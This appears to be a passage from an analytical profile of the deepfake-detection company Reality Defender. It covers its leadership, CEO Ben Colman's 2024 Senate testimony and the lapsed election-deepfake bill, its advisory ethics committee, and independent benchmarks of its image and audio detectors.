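Reality Defender (2025) announced Lisle's appointment as CTO on 24 July 2025, so Shahriyari had presumably given up that post by then. He may have done so some weeks earlier, because Colman, in *Welcoming Alex Lisle as Reality Defender's CTO*, praised work that Lisle had already done in the job. Colman did not mention Shahriyari. Bharaj stopped being chief scientist before November 2026, but neither he nor the company seems to have announced a date.

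Colman hired Lisle to reach people beyond the company's large customers. Lisle had spent 25 years turning complicated security technology into products that many people could use. The company also hired Brian Levin as chief revenue officer in 2025. Colman called him "a massive step forward" in *Why We Brought Brian Levin on Board as Chief Revenue Officer*. Levin was not on the company's leadership list in November 2026, but the page with that list was not fully up to date. It still listed one adviser, Keith Enright, in a law-firm job that he had left by the time Colman interviewed him for the company's website.

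The advisers also show which customers Colman wants. In April 2025 the company formed a Government Advisory Board of people from defence, intelligence and national security (Reality Defender, 2025). The wider council now includes a retired CIA official, three retired generals and Michael Aiello, who had worked with Colman on FinID at Goldman Sachs.

### The Senate hearing of April 2024

Colman's most prominent public appearance was on 16 April 2024, before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Three months earlier, a robocall in a cloned version of President Biden's voice had told voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. Colman began by playing three fake audio clips, made with the help of Senator Blumenthal's office, and asking the room which were real.

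Colman wanted Congress to make platforms responsible for finding and urgently removing dangerous deepfakes. He also wanted penalties for people who use deepfakes to deceive, and for platforms that fail to stop them spreading. His main reason was that a fake can reach millions of people within minutes, while exposing it takes hours or days and the correction reaches far fewer of them. He said the platforms had also cut the trust and safety teams that used to deal with such material. In his written testimony for Reality Defender, he complained that platforms asked users to label AI-generated content but did not penalise those who refused.

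Some of his evidence was imprecise. He cited interference in recent elections in Taiwan and "Slovenia", but he probably meant Slovakia, where a fake recording of a party leader circulated just before the 2023 election. He also said that a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a $100 billion flash crash before the market recovered, but gave no source for the figure.

When Senator Josh Hawley asked about schoolboys who make fake nude pictures of classmates, Colman replied that platforms already check uploads for violence, child abuse and copyrighted songs, and that a scan for AI-generated media would be one more check in the same process. "We need regulations to require the platforms themselves to use us," he said.

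Gupta immediately pointed out that this plan would miss pictures shared on encrypted services like WhatsApp, where the platform cannot see the content. He preferred to alter photographs in advance, so that an app that tries to undress the person in the picture produces garbage. Hawley objected that platforms already had to look for child abuse material and were still overrun with it. He thought they would change only if ordinary people could sue them. Colman's comparison with existing scans shows that a new one is technically feasible, but Hawley's point is a good reason to doubt that a legal duty to scan would be enough.

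Amy Klobuchar asked why a disclaimer under a fake video was not enough. Colman said the New Hampshire call was a single recording sent to many people, and that the next step would be live fakes aimed at one person. An election official might get a call in a familiar voice saying that a polling place had moved. Scanning uploads to a platform would not catch that call, so the threat is a better argument for buying live voice checks than for the law he was asking for.

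Colman was also inconsistent about what platforms should do once they find a fake. His written testimony called for mandatory removal and objected to leaving the decision to the average American. Under questioning he asked for much less, telling Klobuchar that the "bare minimum" was a warning that something might be fake, after which users could decide whether to see it. He told Mazie Hirono that other countries had begun with the same step. The milder version suits his technology better, because a detector that reports a 62 percent chance of manipulation gives a platform grounds for a warning but hardly for deleting a post.

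### Three sellers and one election official

Three of the four witnesses ran companies that sold deepfake detection, and the fourth was David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state. A law that made platforms scan every upload would have created customers for all three companies, and Colman made the connection unusually plain with the words "use us". He also complained that some technology companies had cut their spending on "software from any of us". The law could have opened a largely new market for Reality Defender, which sold mostly to banks.

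There was still a good case for hearing from Ahmed, Colman and Gupta. They had examined actual fakes and knew what the software could do, and their commercial interest was public because Blumenthal introduced each of them by company. A senator who listened to all three would also have learned the main weakness of each approach, because they disagreed. Ahmed recommended watermarks for all election audio, Colman said that criminals would ignore them, and Gupta wanted several defences at once because each would miss something.

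Scanlan, who had no commercial interest in the issue, was the least alarmed about the robocall itself. He said it had reached between 5,000 and 25,000 voters, turnout had still broken a record, and a human impressionist could have done the same. But he worried about how easily an amateur had made it. The panel included no one from a social media platform and no free speech specialist, so nobody on it was well placed to challenge the mandate Colman proposed.

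### What became of the bill

Colman supported the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill from Senators Klobuchar, Hawley and several others. It would have banned distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated audio or images of candidates for federal office (U.S. Congress, *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*, 2024). The Senate Rules Committee approved the bill by nine votes to two on 15 May 2024 (The Tech Oversight Project, 2024), and it went onto the Senate's calendar the same day (LegiScan, *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*).

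On 31 July Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the debate and the vote but fails if one senator objects. Deb Fischer, a Republican from Nebraska, objected. In the Congressional Record (2024), she argued that the bill was too broad, that it would cover political advertisements made with common editing programs, and that its vague terms would discourage lawful speech. Klobuchar answered that lawyers from both parties had drafted it narrowly, with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

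Colman did not answer Fischer's objection in his testimony. A detector can't tell satire from deceit, so someone would still have to judge what the law allowed. The bill was also narrower than his proposal. Klobuchar described a ban, a duty to take fakes down and a right for candidates to sue, but she did not mention a duty to scan uploads. The states moved faster than Congress. Klobuchar counted 11 states with laws on election deepfakes at the April hearing and 18 by the end of July.

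### The ethics committee

In May 2026 Reality Defender formed an ethics committee with three members: Keith Enright, formerly Google's chief privacy officer; Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who directs Yale's Digital Ethics Center; and Yoel Roth, who ran trust and safety at Twitter before moving to Match Group, which owns Tinder. In *Detection Has a Power Problem. Meet Reality Defender’s Ethics Committee*, Colman wrote, "Most ethics committees are theater," and promised that this one would be different.

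Floridi made the main argument for the committee in an interview with Colman, *Detection is Foundational, Not Secondary*. As more institutions rely on detectors, the companies that make them gain the power to settle what counts as authentic when people disagree. Floridi calls this the verifier's power. He worries less that detection will fail than that it will work well enough for people to stop questioning it. Someone whose genuine recording gets a high score would have to dispute a result that everyone else trusts.

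Even an accurate detector can put many people in that position, because genuine calls far outnumber fake ones. If 100 of a million calls are fake and a bank's detector flags 1 percent of the genuine ones, it will flag about 10,000 genuine calls and at most 100 fakes. For half of the flagged calls to be fake, the detector would have to catch every fake and flag only about one genuine call in 10,000. The bank can ask flagged callers for more proof of identity instead of hanging up on them, but someone has to decide how much inconvenience is acceptable.

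Colman asked the committee to consider how the company should handle false positives and express uncertainty, and who may see flagged material and for how long. He also asked what the company owes to workers whose employers require them to go through its authentication product, RealMeeting, and what it should do if a regulator wants to use its scores as evidence.

The committee's authority looks purely advisory. Colman said that it would "advise us", and the company lists its members with its other advisers. He has not announced any power to block a product, right to see internal test results or commitment to publish members' objections. He said that all three had refused companies before, which is a reason to expect frank advice, but Colman can still ignore it. In *Detection Is One Part of the Stack*, Roth described his role to Colman modestly, as "helping to put tradeoffs on the table".

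Roth disagreed with the company's usual message, saying it was still not obvious that the predicted flood of AI-generated fakes had arrived. When software that invents realistic faces first appeared, he recalled, bad actors on Twitter mostly downloaded ready-made examples from a website instead of making their own. Enright's view was more convenient for a company that sells detection. He told Colman in *Risk Management Is the Steering, Not the Brake* that once reliable detection is on the market, platforms will find it harder to claim they could not have known about a fake.

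Colman also argued that if detection companies didn't build their own oversight, regulators would build it "badly". Two years earlier he had asked Congress to make platforms use detectors. The two positions are compatible, but under them the law would require his potential customers to use detectors, while oversight of his own company would be voluntary.

### Awards and independent tests

Reality Defender has won many awards. Its Y Combinator profile lists first place in the RSA Conference's 2024 contest for the most innovative start-up, a prominent cybersecurity prize, and in a 2025 challenge run by the US and Japanese defence establishments. Some of the other awards come from organisations with ties to the company. JPMorgan, a customer according to AWS, put it in a hall of innovation. SINET gave it an award in 2024, and SINET's chairman now sits on Reality Defender's advisory council.

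The research firm Gartner named Reality Defender a "Market Shaper" in deepfake detection in June 2026. Companies often consult Gartner before they buy software, so the listing may well help sales. The Gartner label and a start-up prize show that informed people took the company seriously, but neither measures how often its detection tools make mistakes.

Independent tests give a better idea of the product's accuracy, and its results on images are good. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested nine commercial tools on 232 political images from social media. Reality Defender was the most accurate, at 93.5 percent. Most of the images were fake, so a program that called every image fake would have scored about 86 percent, and only four of the tools beat that. The researchers also tested three commercial tools on video, but not Reality Defender, and all three scored lower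 than a program that called every video fake would have. They warned against treating the results as a ranking of the best tools.

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on 100 images chosen to be difficult, including face swaps and small AI edits to real photographs. Reality Defender came second, catching 66 of the 79 fakes and wrongly flagging two of the 21 real images. That is a false-alarm rate of nearly 10 percent, but with so few real images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 30 percent. The test is better evidence that the product beats most of its competitors than of how often it would be wrong in use.

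The worst result is for audio, the medium that matters most to the company's bank customers. In May 2026 Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, published its *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*. Reality Defender was right about 71.3 percent of the clips it judged and flagged 53.7 percent of the real ones as fake. At that false-alarm rate, the bank in the example would flag more than half a million genuine callers. Reality Defender also did not evaluate clips shorter than 1.5 seconds, and it needed about 15 seconds to process 10 seconds of sound, which is too slow for a live call.

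This result warrants caution. Resemble AI came first, and it had previously used Podonos to evaluate one of its own voice generators. In *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark Results*, its chief executive and Colman's fellow witness, Ahmed (2026), used the figures to criticise Reality Defender at length. He also acknowledged that the clips were all in English and that Podonos had used each vendor's default threshold, which customers can often change. The threshold matters because Reality Defender missed only about 4 percent of the fakes if, as the other published scores suggest, the test had equal numbers of real and fake clips. With a higher threshold, it would have missed more fakes but raised fewer false alarms. The version that banks use on live calls may also differ from the one that Podonos tested.

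Even so, Podonos kept the correct answers private and scored every system the same way, and three other commercial detectors made far fewer false alarms than Reality Defender's. Reality Defender ranked seventh on a later version of the leaderboard, in Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, after more companies had joined. Without a published test on real bank calls, these poor results are the most direct public evidence about its audio detector.

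Reality Defender criticizes such tests, arguing that laboratory datasets leave out background noise, the compression of internet calls and fakes made with newer tools. Researchers at Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human-rights group Witness share some of that concern. In 2026 they released a benchmark with fakes from many generators, which they plan to update every spring and fall. One of them, Thomas Roca of Microsoft, warned that detectors can do well on familiar test sets and badly elsewhere. "AI in the lab is not AI in the wild," he said, according to Biometric Update's *New Reality Defender Ethics Committee not mere theater, says CEO*. His warning applies equally to Reality Defender's good results on images and its bad result on audio.
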